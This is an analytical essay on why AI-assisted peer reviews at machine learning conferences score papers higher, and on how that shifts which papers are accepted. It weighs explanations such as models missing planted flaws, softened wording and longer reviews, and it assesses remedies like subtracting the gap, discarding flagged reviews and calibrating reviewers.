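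The AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 could show a much weaker version of this. Moving each rating a tenth of the way toward 8 would raise a 4 by 0.4 points and leave an 8 unchanged, which is close to what Sharma and colleagues found. But 8 is near the top of the scale, so reviewers who moved their ratings this way would be avoiding low ratings more than extreme ones.

Many of the models that used a narrow range of scores in Guo's results were harsher than people, so a narrow range doesn't require leniency. To test whether AI-assisted reviewers avoid extremes in practice, researchers could count how often AI-assisted and human reviews of the same papers give the lowest and highest ratings. If they do, both ratings should be rarer in the AI-assisted reviews.

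### Missing a paper's flaws

Authors present their work in the best light, and a model that takes their claims at face value will rate a flawed paper as if it were sound. Strong papers have fewer serious flaws to miss, so this explanation predicts the ICLR pattern without further assumptions. It is also consistent with the higher scores that *Style over Substance?* reports for confident wording.

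Researchers test for missed flaws by planting errors in papers. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) compared AI reviews of papers with planted errors to AI reviews of harmlessly edited papers. Some of the planted errors turned a correlation into a cause, and others weakened a result but kept the conclusion that rested on it. The two sets of reviews gave about the same scores and did not differ significantly in how negative they were or how much they discussed soundness. As a check, they also constructed reviews that mentioned the planted flaw and lowered the score, and their method detected the difference. The AI reviewers ran on older models such as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1.

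*ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 of these damaged papers to measure how often reviews identified the planted error. The best system identified 27%, and three others identified 15 to 21%. Alharbi's two models found 12.1% of 145 planted errors, or 22.2% when prompted to cross-check the paper's claims. Giving Qwen the figures as well as the text raised the scores it gave by 0.5 to 0.9 points but cut its detection rate from 11% to 6%.

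Newer models can catch far more errors. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) planted 180 errors in 15 machine learning papers, from typos to abstracts that contradicted the results. It asked for a referee report first with a one-sentence prompt, and then with 978 lines of instructions.

| Model | Errors found with one sentence | Errors found with full instructions |
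|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64% | 81% |

The prompt mattered in earlier models too. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a test on 13 papers in which GPT-4 did poorly at finding flaws when asked for a review, but did better when asked to look for errors. A hurried reviewer probably writes something closer to the one-sentence prompt.

If missed flaws cause leniency, the models that miss the most flaws should give the highest scores. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 of them, GPT-5.4 caught 56 or 60 depending on its settings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 42. Gemini was also the most lenient of the three towards rejected ICLR papers in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study, which fits the prediction. Claude Opus 4.8 doesn't fit, because it caught 52 of Litvak's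 errors, fewer than Opus 4.6, but Guo found it stricter. This is weak support because there are so few models and the papers come from two different fields.

In Zhu and colleagues' study, GPT-5-mini's ratings exceeded human ratings more often in theory and optimisation, where a reviewer may have to check proofs, than in general machine learning.

Missed flaws can explain the gap only if models miss more of them than people do, and none of this shows that they do. Alharbi, Litvak, and Zubeldia and colleagues did not have human reviewers look for the same errors. Human reviewers may also do badly. Kim and colleagues mention an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw.

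Models seem particularly poor at noticing what a paper leaves out. The seven of Litvak's errors that no system caught were all deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. *ProReviewer* also sometimes recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

Models may also give less weight to other weaknesses than human reviewers do. In the comparison of about 9,000 papers from ICLR 2026, human reviews were 58% more likely than AI reviews to list poor clarity as a weakness. Unlike a human reader, a model can process confusing prose without getting tired or annoyed, so a badly written paper may lose fewer points.

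### Reviewers who would have been lenient anyway

Liang and colleagues linked AI text to late submission, low confidence and fewer replies to authors, but they make no causal claim. They suggest that the shortage of reviewers may lead some people to agree to review too many papers and then rely on a model to cope.

If rushed reviewers are more lenient and more likely to use AI, AI-assisted reviews will score higher even when the model doesn't affect the scores. Rushed reviewers miss flaws, as a model can, so weak papers would gain the most in either case. Comparing the gains of weak and strong papers therefore can't show whether the model or the reviewer missed the flaws. But it is an assumption that rushed reviewers are more lenient, since they might also reject a paper after a quick look.

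Conferences know who wrote each review, so they could check whether the reviewers who use AI now already scored papers higher than their co-reviewers did in 2022, before ChatGPT. If so, the higher scores probably come from those reviewers' own leniency rather than from AI.

ICML could also compare reviewers who asked for its permissive rule with those who accepted either rule and were assigned the permissive one. Pangram's labels suggest that the two groups differed only slightly in their AI use, so a clear difference in their scores on the same papers would mostly reflect other differences between the reviewers.

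### Softer wording, then a higher rating

A reviewer who asks a model to polish a harsh draft may get a milder one back, reread it, and raise the rating to match. The softening is plausible because models can change what a text means when they edit it. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, three models revised 86 student essays about self-driving cars. One student had written that the advantages did not outweigh the drawbacks. An edit meant to correct only the grammar changed this to the drawbacks not outweighing the advantages.

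More general revisions raised the share of positive words by 37 to 54% and the share of negative words by 24 to 38%. So the models added both positive and negative emphasis, but more of it was positive.

In an experiment from the same paper, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use a model. Essays by heavy users were 69% more likely to stay neutral than essays by people without a model. In a review, a drift toward neutral would soften both praise and criticism, which looks more like score compression than inflation. Self-selection is also a problem here, as at ICLR, because the heavy users chose to rely on the model and may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

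No experiment has isolated the effect of softer wording on ratings. The randomised feedback trial at ICLR 2025 comes closest and found no effect on scores, but its feedback was meant to make comments more specific, not gentler. The ICML trial let reviewers polish their reviews with AI and found almost no effect on scores, but too few reviewers changed their behaviour to rule out a small effect.

A simple test would be to have a model polish human reviews written before ChatGPT, then ask experienced reviewers to guess the rating from either the original or the polished version. If they guess higher ratings for the polished versions, polishing has softened the wording enough to make the reviews seem more favorable.

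### Longer reviews and area chairs

AI could also affect decisions without changing any score, if area chairs trust long, fluent reviews more. To test the effect of length, Goldberg and colleagues stretched ten reviews from an average of 268 words to an average of 755 without adding information, for example by repeating the summary or copying in the paper's abstract. They then randomly assigned 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers (the NeurIPS name for area chairs) to see either the original or the long version. None of them had handled the paper.

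Participants rated the quality of the long versions 0.56 points higher on a 7-point scale. They also rated the long versions' coverage of the required topics 0.83 points higher on a 5-point scale, although the content was the same. Among the 124 meta-reviewers, the difference in overall quality ratings was 0.39 points (p = 0.04).

AI-assisted reviews may score higher partly because they are longer. At ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues found that an extra 1,000 characters was associated with a quality rating 0.20 standard deviations higher, based on the spread of an area chair's own ratings. This doesn't show that length itself raises ratings, since longer reviews may also be better. In the comparison of papers, reviews under the permissive rule were 250 characters longer, which would predict a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. The actual difference was 0.08, and it fell to 0.04 after Kim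 and colleagues adjusted for length.

Both results are about how good a review looks, not whether the chair follows it. A chair who gives long reviews more weight would presumably do so for negative ones too, so length would help a paper only when the review is favourable. Real decisions provide little evidence that chairs give longer or AI-assisted reviews more weight. Reviews under ICML's permissive rule were longer, but the acceptance rate was no higher. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews agreed with the final decision less often than human reviews did.

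Organisers could answer the question with one change to Goldberg and colleagues' method. They could lengthen one review of a borderline paper at random, show area chairs all of the paper's reviews, and ask them for a decision.

### What the existing studies can separate

Each design excludes some explanations and leaves others mixed together.

| Design | What it can separate | What it leaves mixed |
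|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper at ICLR | Better papers from more generous reviews | The model's influence and the reviewer's own leniency |
| The same comparison, sorted by quality | General praise from leniency toward weak papers | A model that misses flaws and a reviewer who does |
| Papers scored by a model alone | The model's leniency from the reviewer's | How much of it reaches the submitted score |
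| Planted errors | Missed flaws from flaws that the model found but forgave | Whether human reviewers would have missed them too |
| ICML's trial of two rules | The effect of a rule from differences between reviewers | Different uses of AI, and reviewers who ignore the rule |

Missed flaws seem to fit the ICLR pattern best, and a general habit of praise worst, but the evidence doesn't show whether the model or a rushed reviewer missed the flaws. We would expect the near-zero result at ICML if AI-assisted reviewers would have been just as lenient without AI, but also if AI inflated scores and the rules barely changed who used it.

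### The missing experiment

To separate the effect of AI from differences between reviewers, an experiment would have to give the same reviewers access to a model for some papers and not others, at random. Reviewers would also have to enter a provisional rating after reading each paper, before the review form either gave them access to the model or withheld it. They would then write the review and enter a final rating. Reviewers also change their ratings without AI, so the effect of the model is the average change with it minus the average change without it.

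Reviewers give the provisional ratings before anyone uses the model, so these ratings would show whether the people who later use it most are lenient anyway, that is, whether they already rate the same papers higher than others do.

The review form could also offer reviewers different tools at random, such as one that only polishes text and one that lists a paper's strengths and weaknesses. If polishing alone raised ratings, reviewers would be adjusting their ratings to fit the new wording. If only the list raised them, the cause would more likely be the model's praise or the flaws it missed. With old submissions instead of live ones, the organisers could plant errors in some papers and check whether ratings rise mainly when the model misses them.

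Giving a provisional rating could weaken the effect, since people tend to stick to a number they have already written down. Some reviewers should therefore have the model from the start and give only a final rating.

Such a trial could be small. ICML's rules changed AI use in only about 13 reviews in 100, so detecting the larger ICLR estimate there would have taken roughly 27,000 papers. If every reviewer given a model used it and no other reviewer used one, the difference in average scores would be about eight times as large. The number of papers needed falls with the square of the difference, so about 450 would be enough. Detecting the smaller ICLR estimate would take about 1,400.

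The NeurIPS 2026 experiment could answer most of these questions if reviewers also recorded a rating before using the model. ICLR 2027 collects original assessments, but they can't replace these ratings because its reviewers choose whether to use a model.

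## How a shift in scores changes which papers are accepted

Whatever makes AI-assisted reviews more generous, the extra points change the list of accepted papers only if some papers gain more than others. Write the average score of paper $i$ as

$$M_i = G_i + b_i + \varepsilon_i.$$

$G_i$ is the paper's quality, defined here as the average score that a very large number of human reviewers would give it. The bias $b_i$ is the amount added to the paper's score because some of its reviewers used AI. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ is the luck of drawing lenient or harsh reviewers.

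### Ten papers and three places

Suppose ten papers compete for three places. The scores in the table are invented and leave out noise. In one column, every paper gains half a point. In another, a coin flip decides whether each paper gains half a point, and an asterisk marks those that do. In the last column, reviewers move every score halfway toward 7, so weak papers gain the most.

| Paper | No bias | Half a point for all | Half a point by coin flip | Halfway toward 7 |
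|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.00 | 7.50 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| B | 6.50 | 7.00 | 7.00* | 6.75 |
| C | 6.00 | 6.50 | 6.00 | 6.50 |
| D | 5.75 | 6.25 | 6.25* | 6.38 |
| E | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.25 | 6.13 |
| F | 5.00 | 5.50 | 5.50* | 6.00 |
| G | 4.50 | 5.00 | 5.00* | 5.75 |
| H | 4.00 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 5.50 |
| I | 3.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 5.25 |
| J | 3.00 | 3.50 | 3.50* | 5.00 |
| **Top three** | A, B, C | A, B, C | A, B, D | A, B, C |
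| **Scores of 6 or more** | A to C | A to D | A to D | A to F |

Adding half a point to every paper's score leaves the top three unchanged. If a coin flip decides whether each paper gets the half point, D replaces C when D gets it and C doesn't, which happens one time in four. The bonus doesn't change the outcome for J, which scores too low to be accepted even with it, or for B, which would be accepted without it. So a random bias makes acceptance partly a matter of chance for papers near the cutoff.

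Moving every score toward 7 also keeps the papers in the same order, but only because the scores in the table have no noise. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) puts the variance among first-round ratings of the same paper at 2.18 for ICLR 2024, so an average of four such ratings has a standard error of about 0.74 points. With that noise, if paper H is two points worse than paper C, it would still outrank C about 3% of the time. If the gap shrinks to one point and the noise stays the same, the chance rises to about 17%. If the noise also halves, the chance stays at about 3%.

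Leniency toward weak papers makes a ranking less informative only if it shrinks the differences between papers more than it shrinks the disagreements between reviewers. In Sharma and colleagues' data, AI-assisted ratings of human-written papers have a standard deviation of 1.55, compared with 1.74 for human ratings. But these figures combine both kinds of variation, so they don't show which shrank more.

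Arbuzov and colleagues simulated something close to this kind of bias. During the discussion with authors, reviewers who start well below the others often raise their ratings. The researchers applied similar changes to simulated reviews, using only the starting ratings and no new information about the papers. Reviewers then agreed more, but the selection got worse. The share of selected papers that were truly in the top 32% by quality fell from 62.8% to 59.6% in 2024 and from 61.3% to 57.7% in 2025. The simulation shows that raising low scores for reasons unrelated to the paper can push out better papers. It doesn't estimate the harm done by real discussions, which do bring new information.

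If a conference accepted every paper with a score of at least 6, inflation would let in more papers without pushing any out. Adding half a point to every score would let in D. Moving scores toward 7 would let in D, E and F, which would lower the average quality of the accepted papers from 6.5 to 5.9. The steady acceptance rates at ICLR and ICML suggest that both are closer to having a fixed number of places.

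### What a slightly higher score is worth

Sharma and colleagues modelled the acceptance of ICLR papers in 2024 and 2025 and found that one extra point of average rating adds 3.327 to the log-odds of acceptance. The table combines this with the two estimates of the score gap between AI-assisted and human reviews to give a rough estimate of how one inflated review affects acceptance. It assumes that a paper has four reviews, one of which is higher by the average gap. The 73.6% is the acceptance rate that Russo Latona and colleagues found for borderline papers with only human reviews.

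| Gap in one review | Rise in the paper's average | Gain at a 50% chance of acceptance | Gain at a 73.6% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 points | 0.035 | 2.9 percentage points | 2.2 percentage points |
| 0.25 points | 0.0625 | 5.2 percentage points | 3.8 percentage points |

The result hardly changes if the 0.14-point average increase comes from one in seven AI-assisted reviews scoring a paper a full point higher. Raising one of a paper's four scores by a full point increases its chance of acceptance from 50% to about 70%. Because this happens in only one of seven cases, the average gain is again just under 3 percentage points.

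For borderline papers, Russo Latona and colleagues reported a gain of 4.9 percentage points, about twice the 2.2 in the table. Their p-value implies a confidence interval of about 0.6 to 9.2, so the two figures are compatible.

The overall effect of 3.1 percentage points is harder to explain. Most papers are far from a 50% chance of acceptance, so a small increase in score does little for them. If average scores follow a bell curve with the spread seen at ICLR 2024, and 30.5% of papers are accepted, a score 0.14 points higher in one review should raise the average paper's chance by only about 0.9 percentage points. A score 0.25 points higher would raise it by about 1.6 percentage points. For an increase of 3.1 percentage points, the AI-assisted review's score would have to be almost half a point higher.

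Chance could explain the difference, since the confidence interval for the 3.1 estimate starts at 0.3. Loose matching of papers could also explain it, as could area chairs finding AI-assisted reviews more persuasive than other reviews with the same score. Detector errors are a poor explanation, because Russo Latona and colleagues used the same labels to estimate both the gap in scores and the gap in acceptance.

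The 3.327 may itself be too high, which would make the discrepancy larger. It comes from final ratings, and Arbuzov and colleagues found that these rise mostly on papers that ICLR later accepts. In 2024, reviewers raised 2,930 ratings on such papers and lowered 45. It isn't clear from the records whether the higher ratings led to acceptance, or whether reviewers raised them once a paper was clearly heading for acceptance. In the second case, an extra point from a lenient reviewer would improve a paper's chances less than the model implies.

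The effect on acceptance also depends on which papers receive the leniency. Sharma and colleagues found the largest gap, 0.4 to 0.5 points, among the weakest papers, where it rarely changes the decision. For a paper with a 1% chance of acceptance, an extra 0.45 points on one of four reviews raises the chance to about 1.4%. If borderline papers receive less leniency, as Sharma and colleagues' results suggest, the table overstates how much they gain.

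A lenient review matters more when papers have fewer reviews and the scale is coarser. By early November, ICLR 2027 papers had about three reviews each, on a four-level scale. Arbuzov and colleagues' simulation of that conference accepts 32% of papers, which puts the cutoff at an average score of 2.33 (two 2s and a 3). About 17% of papers score higher and 21% have exactly that average, so the simulation accepts roughly 70% of the tied papers, chosen at random. If one reviewer gives a 3 instead of a 2, a paper that would have had three 2s goes from certain rejection to about a 70% chance of acceptance. Real area chairs read the reviews instead of choosing at random, but the scores help them less when so many papers are tied.

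### How many places change hands

The acceptance estimate also gives a rough idea of how many papers lost a place at ICLR 2024 because of AI-assisted reviews. Of the 7,404 submissions, 49.4% had at least one such review. Suppose these papers had a chance of acceptance 3.1 percentage points higher than the others, and that the number of places was fixed. The number of places that moved from one group to the other is then

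$$7{,}404 \times 0.494 \times 0.506 \times 0.031 \approx 57.$$

The factor of 0.506 comes from the fixed number of places. Papers with AI-assisted reviews can gain places only if other papers lose them, so each group moves by part of the 3.1 points. With a fixed threshold instead, no paper would have lost a place and ICLR would have accepted about 113 more papers.

ICLR accepted 2,260 papers, so 57 places is about 2.5% of the total. This estimate treats the 3.1 points as the effect of AI use, which the study could not establish. It also applies the 3.1 points to papers with two or more AI-assisted reviews, although the study covered papers with exactly one. The confidence interval for the 3.1 points gives a range of about 6 to 107 places, and using the 0.9 points from the score arithmetic instead gives about 17.

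These figures count only the net movement between the two groups. Papers could also trade places within the group that had AI-assisted reviews if some of those reviews were far too generous and others were not.

### Two committees for the same papers

Even without AI, which papers are accepted depends heavily on which reviewers they get. NeurIPS measured this in 2014 and again in 2021. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in which two separate committees reviewed about 170 of the 1,678 submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the larger repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

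In 2021, the organisers copied a random 10% of submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and area chair. The committees did not know about the experiment. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 (23.0%). If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

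The 23% disagreement rate looks low partly because both committees rejected most papers. When one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time, so about half of the accepted list would change if NeurIPS reviewed every submission again. The correlation between the two committees' average scores barely rose after discussion, from 0.575 to 0.586.

Some of these disagreements involved decisions that area chairs had marked as close calls. The disagreement rate falls to 16.0% if those count as agreement. But for 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

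If ICLR 2024 was about as noisy, a second set of reviewers would have replaced more than 1,000 of its 2,260 accepted papers, whereas AI-assisted reviews may have changed which papers got 57 of those places. Inflated scores also add little to the noise. If one in seven AI-assisted reviews was a full point too high, which would produce the average gap of 0.14, the variance among reviews of the same paper would rise by only about 1%. The rise could be larger, because the same average could come from bigger increases and decreases that partly cancel out.

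That is a reason not to blame AI for most bad decisions, but a bias that reviewers share can do more lasting harm than random noise. Random noise favours nobody in particular, and a rejected paper can be resubmitted to the next conference. A shared bias can affect the paper's scores there too. An experiment like this one also would not detect it, because two committees with the same bias agree with each other. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that, in a sample of 60 papers, scores from two AI reviewers had a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers. If many reviewers copied such scores, a repeat of the NeurIPS experiment could find that peer review had become more consistent, whether or not it had become more accurate.

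### Why accepted papers fall short of their scores

Regressional Goodhart makes accepted papers worse, on average, than their scores suggest. The size of the shortfall depends on how noisy the scores are. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the expected quality of a paper with score $M$ is

$$\mu + r\,(M-\mu), \qquad r = \frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of noise}},$$

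where $\mu$ is the average score of all papers. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate the variance of quality at ICLR 2024 at 0.57. With 3.86 reviews per paper, the variance of the noise is 2.18/3.86, or about 0.56, so $r$ is almost exactly one half. On average, a paper that scores two points above the mean is only one point better than the mean.

The next table uses these figures to show what happens when a conference becomes more selective or collects fewer reviews.

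| Share accepted | Reviews per paper | Average score of accepted papers | Their average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30.5% | 3.86 | 6.09 | 5.48 |
| 5% | 3.86 | 7.07 | 5.97 |
| 30.5% | 2 | 6.35 | 5.38 |
| 5% | 2 | 7.53 | 5.78 |

Accepting 5% of papers instead of 30.5% widens the shortfall from about 0.6 points to 1.1, and having only two reviews per paper widens it further. The accepted papers still get better as the conference becomes more selective, but by less than their scores suggest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can backfire when a measure is occasionally wrong by an enormous amount. Ordinary reviewer noise seems unlikely to have that effect, because a rating scale that stops at 10 limits how wrong a score can be.

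The NeurIPS committees show the same pattern in real decisions. One committee recommended 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other recommended 25, with three in common. If the conference had accepted only these papers, random choices would also have agreed less often because of the low acceptance rate, but the two committees did only 8% better than chance, compared with 35% at the normal rate. This may be partly because the committees chose these papers for their broad appeal as well as their quality.

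AI-assisted reviews make the shortfall slightly worse if they shrink the score differences that reflect quality without reducing the noise. If a quarter of all reviews shrank those differences by a tenth, $r$ would fall from 0.50 to about 0.49. The shortfall would grow much more if a model alone scored every paper and gave them all nearly the same score.

*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat, because Bayes' rule corrects for it. The formula above applies that correction. It estimates each paper's quality more accurately, but it pulls every score toward the mean by the same proportion, so the ranking stays the same unless some scores are less reliable than others, for example because a paper has fewer reviews. When Arbuzov and colleagues ranked simulated papers by estimated quality instead of average score, the accepted list was hardly any better.

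### Subtracting the average gap

The simplest remedy is to subtract the average gap from every AI-assisted score, which would work if the gap were the same for every paper. In the example with ten papers, however, the gap varies because every score moves halfway toward 7. The average increase is just under one point, and subtracting that from all ten scores would leave only A above the threshold of 6, although B and C also deserved to pass.

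The same would happen at ICLR on a smaller scale. Subtracting 0.25 points from AI-assisted reviews would still leave those of weak papers about 0.2 points too high, and would leave those of strong papers 0.25 points too low. A good paper's chance of acceptance, if it was near the acceptance threshold, could fall by up to 5 percentage points because a reviewer had used AI. The correction would also have to change with each generation of models.

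### Discarding flagged reviews

Removing AI-assisted reviews would also remove their bias, but it would usually add more error than it removed. When a paper with four reviews loses one, the variance of the noise in its average score rises by about 0.18. Keeping a review that is 0.14 points too high adds a squared error of only about 0.001. Even a review 1.62 points too high, as GPT-4o's were on average, would add about 0.16. This comparison assumes that the review otherwise tracks quality as well as a human one. Discarding therefore makes sense for scores copied from a model that rates nearly every paper the same, since these contain almost no information, but not for the typical AI-assisted review.

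Pangram labelled 15,899 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. If these were discarded, replacing them would take about 24 working years, assuming three hours per review as Arbuzov and colleagues do.

Discarding the reviews that detectors flag would also remove some by people who had followed the rules. Saha and colleagues found that Pangram labelled 3.1% of AI-polished human reviews as AI. At that rate, if reviewers had polished a third of ICLR 2026's 76,139 reviews, nearly 800 would be wrongly discarded. Some polished reviews do contain AI-written content, because models tend to add their own when the reviewer also uploads the paper, and detectors flag those reviews more often.

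The binary detectors in *SnapJudge* (2026), which sort text only into human and AI, did worse, flagging 17 to 42% of the same kind of polished review. Adding a separate category for polished text cut this to 3% or less. However, the improved detectors rarely assigned text from recent scientific papers to the new category. People's real use of AI may therefore produce text unlike the polished text in the benchmark, in which case the 3% may not hold at a conference.

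Kim and colleagues report that ICML's hidden instructions had about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing even one false alarm among roughly 53,000 reviews. But the method flagged only 1.5% of those reviews, far fewer than Pangram classified as containing AI text, so discarding the flagged reviews would leave most of any inflation in place. In 2026, ICLR instead let its area chairs decide what to do about flagged reviews. It also said it would remove from its pool any reviewers who repeatedly wrote low-quality reviews, which may improve later conferences but doesn't correct any scores.

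### Calibrating each reviewer

A conference could also correct for lenient reviewers without asking whether they used AI. *Least Square Calibration for Peer Review* (2021) describes earlier methods that adjust each reviewer's scores by a fixed amount, such as subtracting a point from the scores of a reviewer who always scores a point too high. Its own method allows each reviewer to use a different linear scale, and can recover the true quality of the papers if the scores contain no noise and certain other conditions hold.

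Real scores are noisy, and each reviewer handles few papers, about three on average at ICLR 2024. Comparing a reviewer's three ratings with those of their co-reviewers estimates their leniency with a standard error of about one point, several times the average effect of AI. Fully correcting scores for this estimated leniency would therefore add more error than it removed. Data from several years would help with reviewers who are always lenient, but not with those who use AI for some papers and not others.

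*What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) suggests using the text of reviews as well as the scores. Software could then flag a review that lists serious flaws but gives a high rating. This check would be less reliable for AI-assisted reviews if the model had softened or omitted the criticism.

*Calibrating "Cheap Signals" in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) proposes asking reviewers to predict each other's ratings. If something superficial, such as a long proof, raises everyone's ratings, reviewers may expect this and raise their predictions too, so the predictions can reveal the shared bias. The method depends on this adjustment, which reviewers would not make if they copied a model's rating without knowing that the model was lenient. They could also ask the same model for the prediction.

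### AI comments without a score

The 2026 AAAI conference added AI reviews that offered comments and left the judgement to people. According to *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, survey respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors. But respondents also found the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to make technical mistakes.

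If the model gives no score, it can't raise a paper's average directly, but its comments can still influence reviewers who read them before choosing their own ratings. If reviewers submit their ratings first and see the comments afterwards, any change to a rating is visible and the reviewer can be asked to explain it. In the ICLR 2025 trial, reviewers received AI feedback after they had chosen their scores, and the feedback had no detectable effect on those scores.

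*Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes instead using a model to compare papers and find the borderline ones that need extra human reviewers. Adding two reviews to a paper that has four would cut the standard error of its average score from about 0.74 to 0.60 points. If the model picked the wrong papers, the conference would waste some reviewing time, but the model's comparisons would not add points to any paper's score.
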